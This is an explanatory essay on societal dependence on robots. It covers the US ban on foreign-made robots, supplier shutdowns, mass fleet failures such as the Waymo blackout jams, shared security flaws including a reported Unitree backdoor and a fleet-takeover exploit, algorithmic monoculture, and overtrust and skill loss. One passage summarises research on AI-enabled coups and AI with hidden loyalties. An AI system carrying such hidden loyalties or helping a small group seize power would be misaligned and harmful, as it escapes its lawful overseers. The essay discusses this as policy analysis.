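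A robot counts as foreign unless it is made in the United States and American components make up more than 65% of its component costs. The threshold rises to 75% in 2029. Parts from allied countries count as foreign. A robot assembled in Ohio with $12,000 of American parts, $5,000 of Japanese parts and $3,000 of Chinese parts would fail the test at 60%. It would still fail if its maker replaced every Chinese part with a Japanese one at the same price. But if the maker replaced $1,500 of the Japanese parts with American ones at the same price, the robot would pass at 67.5% with all its Chinese parts in place.

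The ban applies only to new models. The FCC (2026) said in a fact sheet that people may keep the robots they own, shops may continue to sell and import models it has already authorised, and federal agencies may buy any robots they choose. Makers of new foreign models can apply to the Department of War (formerly the Department of Defense) for an exemption until 1 January 2028. According to Sidley, applicants must state how many people they will hire in the United States, how much factory space they will add and how much they will invest, and then report their progress every quarter.

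Without a further waiver, the ban would have made existing robots less safe, because FCC rules have barred changes to equipment on the list, including security patches, since December 2025. Until at least 1 January 2029, the FCC's *Office of Engineering and Technology Announces Waiver of Prohibitions* (2026) allows software updates that reduce harm to consumers. Hardware changes still need separate permission.

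Congress had been considering narrower measures. *US eyes ban on Chinese humanoid robots as US-China tech rivalry intensifies* (Chen, 2026) describes a defence bill that the House of Representatives passed in July. Its Section 163 would stop the Pentagon from buying, leasing or operating humanoids linked to China, Russia, Iran and other designated adversaries. A separate proposal, the GUARD Act, would have the government assess Chinese humanoids and robot dogs for the Covered List. Both proposals target particular countries, whereas the FCC's ban applies equally to robots from Sweden, Japan and China.

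### Security, supply and protectionism

A connected robot has cameras, microphones and motors, so anyone who takes control of it remotely can watch a building and act inside it. In its determination, the government warned that foreign intelligence services might use data from robots or that attackers might "remotely commandeer the robots". According to K&L Gates' *FCC Adds Foreign Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026), someone had recently gained remote access to thousands of foreign-made robots in American homes, reportedly as many as 7,000. Sidley adds that the flaw exposed camera feeds and room maps.

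This is good evidence that home robots can be insecure, but weaker evidence for a ban based on where they are made. An American vacuum cleaner with the same flaw would have been just as easy to break into. The ban also does not affect the robots already in those homes, so they may stay there. The Department of War considers the origin of a robot's software when it decides on exemptions, but a robot built in the United States from mostly American parts needs no exemption, so its software can come from anywhere.

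The argument is stronger when applied to updates. A foreign government might order a maker to send its robots a harmful update, and Robbins warned in his testimony that updates could let robots "physically disrupt" their surroundings. An American maker is less exposed to such an order. But the waiver for existing robots still allows updates until at least 2029, because blocking them would have left known flaws unrepaired.

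On supply, *Robotic vacuums may soon be banned. Here's why* (2026) quotes the FCC's concern about foreign entities that could disrupt supplies "at a time of their choosing". Tesla's trouble with magnets shows that this fear is realistic. Robbins argued that delay would worsen the dependence, because every additional Chinese robot in use makes a later change of policy harder. In the terms used above, the loss and the cost of replacement both grow with the number of robots. His association has an interest in the outcome, but the point is sound.

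Critics can fairly call the ban protectionist. Kangyuxiao Li, an analyst at Morningstar, told the Associated Press that it "protects U.S. developers from potential price competition" and would not materially slow China's progress, because China has a large home market and opportunities elsewhere. Omdia expects Chinese makers to target Europe. The conditions for an exemption also suggest protectionism, since a promise to build a factory in Texas does not fix a camera that leaks pictures. The treatment of allies is also hard to justify on security grounds. Robbins named Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and European countries as partners the United States should work with, yet their components count against a robot as much as Chinese ones do.

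A protectionist measure can still reduce a real risk. Lian Jye Su of Omdia raised a more immediate concern, that the ban could disrupt joint work such as Nvidia's design with Unitree. American developers would then lose a cheap robot body for testing their own models.

### Exemptions since July

Davis (2026), in *FCC Grants First Robotics Ban Exemption to a Robomower Company*, reported in September that virtually no robots met the ban's requirements, so the flow of new models had nearly stopped. The first exemption went to four lawnmower platforms from the Swedish company Husqvarna, which plans to launch them in the United States in 2027. Husqvarna's exemption has no end date, unlike those for internet routers that the government announced at the same time.

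Intel uses automated vehicles to carry silicon wafers and supplies around its chip factories, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel asks FCC for waiver to buy foreign robots*. On 16 October it asked the FCC for permission to keep servicing and modifying them. EconoTimes' *FCC Grants Intel One-Year Waiver for Specified AGVs at U.S. Semiconductor Facilities* (2026) reports that Intel had used such vehicles for more than 20 years, had found no proven American alternative that met its needs, and expected a replacement to take years. Intel was also unsure whether the ban covered its vehicles.

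The FCC granted the waiver within a week. Reuters' *FCC grants Intel waiver for foreign-made robotic devices* (2026) quotes its reason, which was to prevent "potential disruptions" to domestic chipmaking for Intel's customers. Intel clearly meets both conditions for dependence, because the loss would be large and replacement would be slow. However, the threat to its supply came from a decision in Washington, and no foreign supplier had threatened to withdraw anything.

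The waiver lasts one year, so if Intel is right about how long it needs, it will have to ask for another. In *Covered List Roundup*, the law firm Wiley describes this as the first waiver for hardware changes to an already authorised robot and expects the FCC to consider more while it works on permanent rules. A chipmaker of national importance can probably get one, but a care company with 200 ageing robots is less certain to.

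### Whether a ban reduces dependence or moves it

A simple calculation shows what the answer turns on. Suppose there is a 5% chance each year that China halts exports of robots, which would cut off every Chinese supplier at once. Suppose also that two American makers could supply a buyer instead, and that each has an independent 10% chance of being unable to deliver. The chance that the buyer has no supplier at all is then

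Chinese makers only: 5%
American makers only: 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%
both: 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.05%.

In this invented example, a buyer limited to American makers faces less risk than one limited to Chinese makers, but a buyer who can use both faces one-twentieth of the risk of the buyer limited to American makers. The ban therefore increases the risk for anyone who would otherwise have been able to buy from both.

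The ban's supporters can reply that buyers would not have kept the full choice for long. If cheap Chinese robots drove both American makers out of business, buyers would end up with the 5% risk. Robbins argued that this happened with drones and that China is now following the same strategy with robots. So the case for the ban depends largely on whether American makers could survive without it, and on whether a gentler measure, such as government orders or subsidies, would keep them in business while leaving buyers free to choose.

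The American makers must also have independent supplies. If both need Chinese magnets, an export halt stops them as well, and the risk rises from 1% to about 6% (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.01), slightly higher than when buying directly from China. The ban does not prevent this because it limits the total cost of foreign components regardless of how hard each one is to replace, so it can allow a magnet that costs a few dollars even if production would stop without it.

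The ban may in time reduce the country's dependence on China. For some years, though, it is likely to leave individual buyers with fewer suppliers and higher prices, and to give more power to the few American companies that qualify.

### When a maker closes its service

Buyers can also lose a domestic supplier to an ordinary business failure. Embodied, a California company, sold a small companion robot called Moxie for about $800. Moxie was meant to help children practise social and emotional skills by talking with them. Most of its ability to converse depended on a language model it reached through Embodied's servers.

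In December 2024, Embodied told customers that it was closing because a funding round had failed, and that its robot Moxie would soon stop working. The robots would stop even though nothing was wrong with their motors, cameras or speakers. Embodied could not offer refunds to most owners. Some parents had to explain to distressed children why a robot they saw as a friend would stop talking, and the company sent parents a letter to help them do so.

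Later that month the company announced a partial fix, a program called OpenMoxie that owners could run on a home computer in place of Embodied's servers. The company's engineers released the code for free. Owners had to give the robot a final update while the old servers were still running, set up the program themselves and open an account with OpenAI, whose models would now generate the robot's replies. This kept the robot working for families with the time and skill to set it up, but they now depended on OpenAI instead of Embodied, though a programmer could adapt the open code to work with another company's model.

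The rescue relied on goodwill, because Embodied had no obligation to write OpenMoxie. Its staff did so when the company had almost no money left. A company that closed more abruptly, or whose creditors wanted to sell the code, might have left owners with no way to keep their robots working.

### What a buyer can arrange in advance

The care company could require the model to run on the robots or on a computer in each building, so the robots would keep working if a cloud service closed. The local model would be less capable, since the best models are often too large to run on a robot. As a compromise, the robots could use the cloud for planning and a smaller local model for simple jobs, such as carrying covered trays. If the local model kept half the fleet's work going, a month without the cloud service would cost £300,000 instead of £600,000.

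Open interfaces, meaning published specifications of how software sends commands to a robot's body and reads its sensors, make it faster to replace the model. If they cut the time to install another model from six months to two, the loss in the table would fall from £3.6 million to £1.2 million. They can't shorten all of the work, because a new model still has to learn how the particular body moves and staff have to test it. Open interfaces also need careful security, because an attacker might use the same access as a new supplier.

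With escrow, a neutral third party keeps a copy of the supplier's code and releases it to customers if the supplier goes bankrupt or breaks its contract. Customers would then have a right to a rescue like OpenMoxie. For a robot, the deposit must include the code, the model's weights and the tools needed to install them, and the supplier must renew it after every update. The care company should also have an engineer rebuild a working robot from the deposit once a year to check that the copy is complete. Escrow is little help against a supplier that stays in business and doubles its fee, unless the contract covers that too.

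A second supplier is the most direct protection and probably the most expensive. If the company ran 100 robots from each of two suppliers, losing one supplier would idle only half the fleet. But staff would have to learn two systems, and the company would gather safety evidence for each version of the software half as fast. Accumulating the 3 million failure-free hours takes 200 robots 750 days, but would take 100 robots more than four years. A second supplier may also fail to protect the company if both suppliers license the same model or buy the same motor.

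For a company of this size, open interfaces, a basic local mode and escrow for the model seem to be the best value. Using two full suppliers makes more sense for a hospital chain or a government, which can spread the cost over thousands of robots.

### Robots in place of workers and soldiers

Dependence also protects the people who are depended on. An employer listens to its workers partly because it would lose a great deal if they left and could not be replaced quickly. Perlo and colleagues warn that robots will make employers less reliant on human workers and less responsive to their needs, and that the resulting concentration of power could make a coup easier.

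*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes how AI could make it easier to seize power illegally. People who attempt a coup have always needed many others to help them, including soldiers to occupy buildings and officials to keep the state running, and any of these can refuse. In August 1991, for example, Soviet special forces declined to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed within days. If machines could do this work, a small group that commanded them would no longer need anyone else's consent. Davidson and colleagues worry about systems that are openly loyal to a leader, systems with secret loyalties built in, and a few people having exclusive access to the most capable AI.

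A fairly small robot force might be dangerous well before robots could replace most soldiers. A few battalions have been enough for some past coups, as long as the rest of the army did not intervene.

Existing robots are far from this. Perlo and colleagues noted in 2025 that armies did not yet widely use fully autonomous robots in combat. But a government that waits until such a force exists might find it too late to set rules for it.

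Robots also need people to charge, repair and update them, so their commander would still depend on those people, though there may be few of them. Persuading or threatening 200 technicians is much easier than winning over 20,000 soldiers, and technicians who work on one component may not know what the fleet is about to do. Their refusal would still matter a lot if spare parts ran out quickly, so they would constrain a commander more in a long occupation than in a coup that is over in two days.

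Robots in the hands of rival groups offer protection only if control is divided in practice. Ten regiments with robots from ten factories would offer little protection if all the robots ran the same model and one office could update it. Davidson and colleagues therefore recommend that no small group control a large share of military AI, and that several independent bodies oversee it. Even if a ban kept foreign governments out, it could make control harder to divide if it left a country with two approved robot makers.

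Human consent was never a perfect safeguard, since soldiers have often obeyed orders to fire on crowds. Robots trained to refuse unlawful orders might do better, and Davidson and colleagues want developers to build AI systems that follow the law whoever gives the command. But someone has to check that the robots have no hidden loyalty that overrides this training. A robot that can refuse its commander is also harder to control, so whoever decides which orders it may refuse would have considerable power.

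## When many robots fail at once

When every robot in a fleet runs the same model, a single cause can make them all fail at once, even if nobody intends any harm. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. The cause may be a bad update, a lost radio link, a security flaw, or an outside event that the shared software handles badly.

### How an average hides the risk

Suppose each of the care company's 200 robots has a 1% chance of stopping on any given day, so two stop on average. If the failures are independent, the chance that 20 or more stop on the same day is

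P(20 or more) = Σ C(200, k) × 0.01^k × 0.99^(200 − k), for k from 20 to 200,

which is about 3 in 100 trillion. The company could run the fleet for the age of the universe and would probably never see such a day.

Now suppose a tenth of each robot's failures come from a cause that stops the whole fleet. Each robot has a 0.9% chance of stopping for its own reasons and a 0.1% chance of stopping along with all the others. The average is still

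200 × 0.009 + 200 × 0.001 = 1.8 + 0.2 = 2,

but all 200 robots now stop about once in 1,000 days.

The company may see no sign of this in its records. There is a 69% chance of a year without a shared failure, and in such a year the company would record an average of 1.8 stops a day, making the fleet look slightly more reliable than it is. The average is also the same whether 200 robots stop on one day or two robots stop on each of 100 days, although carers can easily cover for two robots but not for 200.

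Shared failures are also hard to measure. With 200 robots at work, the company quickly learns how often individual robots fail. But for a cause that stops all of them together, 200 robots provide no more evidence than one. To show with 95% confidence that such failures happen less than once in 1,000 days, the company would need about 3,000 days without a shared failure, or more than eight years.

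### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Fortune (2025) reports that some of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped abruptly at the dark lights with their hazard lights blinking, while others stopped in the middle of intersections, and drivers had to swerve around them.

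Waymo had designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers stop and take turns. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But when its software was uncertain, a car could send a remote assistant a request to confirm that it was safe to cross, and it would wait until someone answered.

Waymo (2026) gave a timeline in a filing to California's utilities regulator. Some signals were dark by noon, but the cars had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 5 p.m., requests from the cars rose well above the usual level, so the cars waited longer for answers and added to the congestion. Waymo suspended its service about 55 minutes later. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that counted as needing outside help. More than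 96% of these stops ended with the car driving on by itself. Not all of the stops were at dark signals, since heavy traffic can also hold up a car.

The county transportation authority, SFCTA, gives a more critical account. It says people had to retrieve Waymo cars by hand at least 63 times. At least three cars obstructed emergency crews. An ambulance lost 40 minutes, and cars also blocked fire crews called to two separate fires, including the one at the substation that had caused the power cut. The authority also says that more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but this is probably the number of stops, not cars, since Waymo had only 829 cars in the area.

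Waymo's cars followed a rule that makes sense for one car, which is to ask when unsure, and the company's account mentions no broken part in them. Waymo says it adopted the rule out of caution in its early deployment, and it has since had to adapt it to a larger fleet. The stoppage happened because every car had the same rule, many met the same problem, and all relied on the same group of people for answers.

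Waymo has since added an alert that warns staff when requests about dark signals suddenly increase. The company can also tell its cars that an area is blacked out, which explains the dark signals and reduces the number of requests. These changes should help in the next power cut but would do less for a surge in requests with another cause. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the law scholar Bryant Walker Smith speculates that if the power cut had also taken down all wireless communications, the cars could not have received any remote help.

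A fault inside the system can have a similar effect. On the evening of 31 March 2026, more than 100 robotaxis run by the Chinese company Baidu stopped in Wuhan. The Associated Press reports that police blamed a "system malfunction". A message on one passenger's screen said that staff would arrive in five minutes, but nobody came, and the passenger eventually got out alone. According to Caixin Global (2026), the failure triggered safety stops that left some passengers stranded on an expressway, and there were minor collisions but no injuries. Stopping may be the safest response when one car develops a fault on a quiet street, but it is much less safe when 100 cars do it in moving traffic.

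### When every robot asks for help

The fan-out formula shows how quickly a surge can overwhelm the staff. In normal conditions, 10 people can supervise the care company's fleet. Suppose a power cut leaves the corridors dark and the robots unsure of what they see, so that each can work for only one minute, instead of 10, before it needs 30 seconds of help. One person can then handle

1 / 0.5 + 1 = 3 robots,

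and the company would need 67 people for its 200 robots.

With only 10 people on duty, most of the fleet would stand still. If each request takes 30 seconds, 10 people can answer 20 requests a minute, so each of the 200 robots gets help once every 10 minutes. In that time it works for one minute, receives help for half a minute and waits for eight and a half. On average, only 20 robots are working at any moment, and the other 180 are blocking corridors.

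Waymo's staffing makes it vulnerable to the same problem. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 remote assistants were on duty worldwide in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. Messages to and from assistants in the United States typically take 150 milliseconds each way, so a car that waits for minutes is waiting for a person to answer. If all 70 assistants served San Francisco alone and each answer took 30 seconds, they would need about six minutes to answer one request from each of 829 cars.

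Outsiders cannot replace the invented 30 seconds with a real figure. Seven companies answered a US senator's questions about remote assistance, but Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that none disclosed how often its assistants step in. Waymo also declined to tell San Francisco's supervisors its ratio of remote operators to cars, although two weeks earlier it had published the figures above.

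The order in which people answer requests also matters. Smith noticed in pictures of the San Francisco jams that some robotaxis were blocking others. An assistant who answers requests in the order they arrive may tell a blocked car to go while the car in front of it is still in the queue. Smith suggests that poor handling of the queue could cause longer delays than the shortage of staff alone would.

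More staff would help, but a company is unlikely to pay 67 people to wait for a rare event that 10 can't handle. It would be cheaper to have robots do something safe when no one answers. A care robot could put down its load and park against the wall, and a car could pull over. They would still stop working, but they would not get in anyone's way.

### One security flaw in several products

A security flaw is a particularly dangerous shared cause of failure because an attacker can choose when to use it. The calculation with a 0.1% daily chance does not apply to an attack timed for a holiday weekend, when the care homes have the fewest staff.

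Researchers found several such flaws in robots made by Unitree, one of the two largest makers of humanoids. Axios' *Chinese robotics manufacturer left backdoor in product* (2025) describes an apparent backdoor, preinstalled on the company's Go1 robot dogs, that let outsiders spy on customers around the world. In September 2025, researchers disclosed another flaw. MITRE's *CVE-2025-35027* (2025), the official record, traces it to basic software shared by several products, including the Go2 and B2 robot dogs and the G1 and H1 humanoids. A hospital that bought these dogs for patrols and these humanoids for deliveries would therefore have had the same weakness in both.

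According to Pandaily, a compromised robot could also take over other Unitree robots nearby without human involvement. If each compromised robot took over one more every minute, a fleet of 200 would be compromised within eight minutes. A care company would probably need longer than that to work out what was happening.

Unitree responded on 29 September that it had completed most of the fixes and would send them out soon, according to Deep News' *Unitree Technology Responds to Robot Security Vulnerabilities* (2025). It also said that its robots work offline by default and promised to improve how it manages permissions. The researchers wanted more from Unitree, arguing in IEEE RAS's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* that making the robots secure is ultimately the company's job. In the meantime, they advise owners to connect the robots only to isolated networks. One researcher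 was worried that a British police force had begun testing the Go2.

A flaw recorded in 2026 is more troubling because it affects the software updates Unitree uses to repair its robots. According to the National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2026-1442*, an unauthorised person could alter an update and the Go2 and other models would still accept it. Owners who install every update promptly are normally safer, but only if the updates are genuine.

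### When everyone relies on the same algorithm

Shared software can also do harm without stopping any robots. Suppose each robot misunderstands the speech of 5% of residents, and a resident meets three robots a day. If the three run different models that fail independently, the chance that all of them misunderstand her is 0.05³, or one in 8,000. If they run the same model and it always fails on the same people, the chance is one in 20. The average error rate is 5% either way, but among 400 residents, the shared model leaves about 20 whom no robot understands.

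*Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) calls this outcome homogenization and measures it by dividing the rate at which every system fails the same person by the rate expected if the systems failed independently. In the example, the ratio is 0.05 / 0.05³ = 400. In experiments on standard fairness datasets, systems that shared training data reliably had more failures in common. The effect was generally stronger for individuals than for social groups, so a company that compared only groups could miss it. Results were mixed for systems built on the same large model, and depended on how developers had adapted it. Robots from two makers that license the same model will therefore not necessarily fail the same people.

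Sharing an algorithm can lower the overall quality of decisions even when nothing goes wrong. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, study two firms that each hire one applicant. Each firm can rank the applicants itself or use an algorithm that is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking. The firms choose in random order, and each hires the highest-ranked applicant still available.

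Suppose three applicants are worth 10, 5 and 0 to whoever hires them. Each firm's own ranking puts the best applicant first 57% of the time, and the algorithm does so 60% of the time. Under the Mallows model, a standard description of rankings with random errors, a firm can expect to hire someone worth:

| | The other firm ranks applicants itself | The other firm uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
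| This firm ranks applicants itself | 6.21 | 6.14 |
| This firm uses the algorithm | 6.38 | 6.18 |

Each firm does better with the algorithm whatever the other does, so both adopt it. But each then gets 6.18, less than the 6.21 they would have got if neither had. If the algorithm wrongly ranks the best applicant last, neither firm hires her, whereas with separate rankings the second firm may notice what the first missed. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, under two fairly natural conditions, there is always some more accurate algorithm that both firms will adopt even though it leaves them worse off. They compare this to Braess's paradox, in which a new road makes everyone's journey slower.

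The loss in this example is only about 0.5%. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates how large the loss can get in a related hiring market and concludes that shared algorithms do not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare there, but it leaves the question open for other models. The result also depends on competition for the same applicants, and two robots carrying trays do not compete. It applies better to two robots looking for a resident who has wandered off, because a second robot with a different model may search a room that the first one's model had ruled out. For robots, though, repeatedly failing the same people seems the more serious of these two dangers.

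### Whether different software helps

The obvious remedy is to use different software on different robots. The care company could run one model on 100 robots and a rival model on the rest. If each model failed on one day in 1,000, and the failures were independent, both would fail on the same day about once every million days, or 2,700 years.

A 1986 experiment casts doubt on the assumption of independence. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 students and teams at two American universities write the same program from the same specification, without working together. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Knight and Leveson ran every version on a million test cases. Six versions never failed, and the others got more than 99% of the cases right.

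Yet two or more versions failed together in 1,255 of the million cases. If the failures had been independent, we would expect only about 130 such cases, given the versions' individual failure rates. Programmers working separately had made mistakes in the same difficult parts of the problem, and had sometimes made the same mistakes.

The experiment used small programs, mostly written by students from a single specification, so the exact ratio means little for robots. But its explanation applies to robots too. A glass door is hard for any robot that relies on cameras, whoever trained its model. Competing models may also have learned from the same public recordings, and findings by Bommasani and colleagues suggest this would give them more failures in common.

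Using two different models still helps when their failures are partly linked. Suppose that on a tenth of the days when one model fails, the other fails too. The whole fleet would then stop once in 10,000 days. That is more often than the once in a million days expected if the failures were independent, but less often than the once in 1,000 days expected with a single model. However, the company would lose half its fleet about once every 500 days, so using two models makes sense only if the remaining 100 robots and the staff can keep the homes running.

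### The case for one shared system

Developers can reply that a shared system needs to be repaired only once. Suppose a model has a hidden fault that causes one accident per 100,000 working hours. A fleet of 200 robots would have its first accident after about 25 days, and the supplier could then fix every robot. If the company instead split the fleet among ten models, each with its own hidden fault, it would have ten first accidents before the suppliers had fixed them all. Each model would also accumulate working hours only a tenth as fast, so its fault would typically stay hidden for 250 days.

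The argument works only for faults that affect one robot at a time, because the first accident serves as a warning. There is no such warning when a fault affects all the robots together, because the first failure is a mass failure. The San Francisco stoppage was mostly of this kind, and an attack on a whole fleet would be too.

Waymo's trouble with roadworks is a fairer test because its cars entered closed lanes a few at a time. ABC7 News' *Waymo pulls nearly 3,900 robotaxis* (2026) reports that cars drove into freeway work zones at least 13 times, six in Phoenix in April and seven in San Francisco in May. Waymo immediately restricted freeway driving. In June it recalled all 3,871 cars with its fifth-generation driving system, according to InsideEVs' *Waymo Just Recalled A Bunch Of Robotaxis*. Waymo could restrict and recall these cars faster than anyone could warn and retrain thousands of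 human drivers.

Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that freeway rides resumed later in the year, but on 5 November three Waymo cars drove into a closed section of Route 101 near San Francisco. California's Department of Motor Vehicles concluded that earlier corrections had not solved the problem and restricted the company's freeway driving six days later. The department called the cars an "imminent hazard", according to Kelety (2026) in *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*. When robots share a system, a company can send a repair to all of them at once, but an incomplete repair leaves the fault in every robot.

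Waymo then stopped freeway rides in every market, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where California's order has no force. A more dependable advantage of central control is that a company can withdraw a dangerous function before it knows how to fix it. It can also act before anything fails. CBS News' *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding* (2026) reports that Waymo suspended its Bay Area service on 18 November because of flooding. ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026) reports that five days later it announced another pause ahead of forecast storms. Passengers lost the whole service at once, but a pause announced in advance gives the company time to bring its cars in.

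The care company could run one model on all 200 robots, which makes faults quicker to find and repair, and give each robot a separate, simpler controller to stop and park it. That controller should have its own sensors and power supply and should not receive updates at the same time as the model. Otherwise a single dirty lens, flat battery or bad update could disable both the model and the controller.

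## Losing the ability to do without robots

When a whole fleet stops, people have to do its work by hand, and they may not be able to. The carers may have relied on the robots more than the robots' reliability warranted, which researchers call overtrust. They may have lost the skill to do the work, or never learned it. Or the company may have given up other things manual work needs, such as a full rota, a training course and hand-operated hoists.

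Overtrust, loss of skill, and loss of staff and equipment can each occur without the others. On the day the robots arrive, experienced carers in a fully staffed home might let one pour tea unwatched because it looks competent. Two years later, the same carers may know exactly how often the robots fail but be out of practice at lifting a resident. In another case, dozens of former carers may still know how to lift people safely, but the company that let them go no longer has their phone numbers and has sold its hoists. Telling carers how often robots fail would reduce overtrust but would not restore their skills, and restoring their skills would not replace the hoists.

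### Following a robot that has made mistakes

In the best-known experiment on overtrust, people followed a robot during a fire alarm minutes after watching it guide them badly. Paul Robinette and colleagues at Georgia Tech describe it in *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (2016). A robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" led each volunteer to a conference room, and half of the 26 people in the main experiment saw it perform poorly on the way. A hidden researcher was steering it, sometimes into the wrong room and twice round in a circle, according to Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016).

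The team then filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. When the volunteers opened the door, the robot directed them to an exit at the back of the building, away from the marked exit they had come in through, and all 26 followed it.

Thirteen people who had seen the robot err are too few to show that everyone would follow such a robot. If only 80% of people would follow it, all 13 people in a group would still do so about one time in 18. The team also ran smaller tests with 16 more people, in which the robot had broken down or gave obviously bad directions. According to Robinette's count in R&D World's *Would You Trust a Robot in a Burning Building?* (2016), 37 of the 42 volunteers across all the tests followed the robot, two waited beside it and three left by the marked exit. This means that 11 of the 16 people in the smaller tests followed it. Some did so even when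 it directed them towards a dark room blocked by furniture.

Following the robot was sometimes reasonable. There was smoke in the hallway the volunteers had used, and a robot that takes a roundabout route to a meeting room may still be able to find the exits. The dark room is a clearer case of overtrust, but very few people were put in that situation. Wagner (2021) also acknowledges in *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research* that it is hard to stage a convincing emergency for people who know they are in an experiment.

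People are less forgiving of robots on a screen. When people tried to find their way out of virtual mazes, their self-reported trust in a robot fell by 53% after it guided them badly (Robinette, Howard and Wagner, 2017, *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations*). In another virtual experiment, which Wagner describes, 75% of people followed a robot that led them all the way to an exit. The figure fell to 60% if the robot had made a mistake earlier, and to less than 12% if a crowd was also running the other way.

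Later experiments confirm that people will follow a physical robot. In *Characterizing Evacuee Behavior during a Robot-Guided Evacuation*, Nayyar, Paik and colleagues (2023) set off a smoke alarm without warning in a study of 112 people, and about 95% followed a robot to a distant, less familiar exit. *Learning Evacuee Models from Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation Experiments* (2023), by the same team, details one condition in which 12 of 14 people followed the robot. But the robot was not made to make mistakes beforehand in that procedure, so it does not test whether people overlook them. *Validation and Evacuee Modeling of Virtual Robot-guided Emergency Evacuation Experiments* repeated a real-world evacuation study in virtual reality and found that people's choice of exit and trust in the robot closely matched the original. People may therefore be more cautious in the screen experiments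 because a screen is less absorbing, rather than because the robot isn't physically there.

Overtrust also occurs without an alarm. In *Piggybacking Robots* (Booth, Tompkin and colleagues, 2017), a robot asked passers-by to let it into locked student dormitories at Harvard. Only 3 of 16 people on their own let in a plain robot, but 16 of 21 did so when it carried a box of cookies and claimed to be making a delivery. Seven of the eight people on their own who thought it might be a bomb threat let it in. *Investigating Human-Robot Overtrust During Crises* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues) defines overtrust as underestimating the harm that could come from following a robot's recommendation, the chance that the recommendation is wrong, or both. The people who thought of a bomb knew how bad the harm could be, so they must have thought a bomb was very unlikely.

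The Georgia Tech team concluded that robots in dangerous situations must either work perfectly or "clearly indicate when they are malfunctioning" (quoted in The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?*). No robot works perfectly, and a robot can report only the faults it detects, so one that has mistaken cleaning fluid for apple juice will pour the fluid without warning.

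### How automation removes practice

A supervisor who knows that a robot can fail still needs to be able to take over. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a paper about factories and flight decks, explains why automation makes this harder. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave people the rest, which usually means watching the machine and taking over when something goes wrong. But physical skills deteriorate without use, and people remember knowledge best when they use it often. The operator therefore has to handle unusual situations, which require more skill than normal operation, after months of less practice than before.

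Operators also lose track of the current situation. Bainbridge noted that people who ran plants by hand might arrive up to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who takes over from a machine in an emergency doesn't have that time. People can't prepare by watching the machine closely either, because even a highly motivated person can't watch effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens.

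Suppose the care company's robots do 1,000 lifts a day and hand over the hardest 1%, or 10 lifts, to carers. If well-practised carers mishandle one hard lift in 50, there will be an accident every five days on average. The supplier then improves the robots so that they hand over only one lift a day. If the carers, who now hardly ever lift anyone, mishandle one in five, accidents will be just as frequent. A company therefore cannot work out the benefit of the improvement from the robots' record alone. Accidents would fall if the carers' error rate rose less than tenfold, so the example does not show that automation is harmful overall.

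Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because people so rarely have to step in. She also warned that the first generation of supervisors conceals this need, because they learned the work by hand and their successors will not have done so. At one plant she knew of, managers had to be present at night because the operators would otherwise switch the process to manual. Doing so may have been the only practice the operators got, though the managers presumably saw it as disobedience.

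### Evidence of lost skills

The best evidence from robots comes from surgery, and it mostly concerns skills that trainees never acquired. In conventional surgery, the senior surgeon needs another pair of hands, so trainees learn by doing part of the operation. With a surgical robot, one surgeon at a console can control all the instruments. Matthew Beane's *Shadow Learning*, published in 2019, compared the two kinds of surgery in American teaching hospitals and found that robotic surgery left trainees with much less to do. Only a minority became competent with the robot, partly by specialising in it early, which weakened their general training, and by practising with less supervision than they were supposed to have. A surgeon steers every movement of these robots, so even a robot with almost no autonomy can deprive people of practice.

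The clearest measurement of experienced doctors losing a skill involves software rather than robots. In 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported on doctors at four Polish centres who had begun using an AI system that highlights possible growths during colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without the system, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before its introduction and 22.4% afterwards, a fall of about a fifth within months. The study was observational, so other changes at the centres may explain part of the fall, and spotting growths on a screen is a different skill from lifting a person.

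A 2014 study of airline pilots suggests that some skills last longer than others. Stephen Casner and colleagues asked 16 pilots to fly a simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots' hand-flying skills had held up fairly well, but many had trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display. If care work is similar, carers may retain the ability to move a resident longer than the ability to plan a morning for 40 residents without the software that assigns the robots' jobs.

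### Reliance and independence in care

Residents may also come to depend on robots, though robots let many of them rely less on carers. A robot that holds a spoon lets someone who cannot move her arms eat without waiting for a carer. She already cannot feed herself, so she does not lose that ability by using the robot. But a resident who can still feed herself slowly may lose strength and coordination if the robot always does it for her. This is a reason to have the robot help only as much as each person needs.

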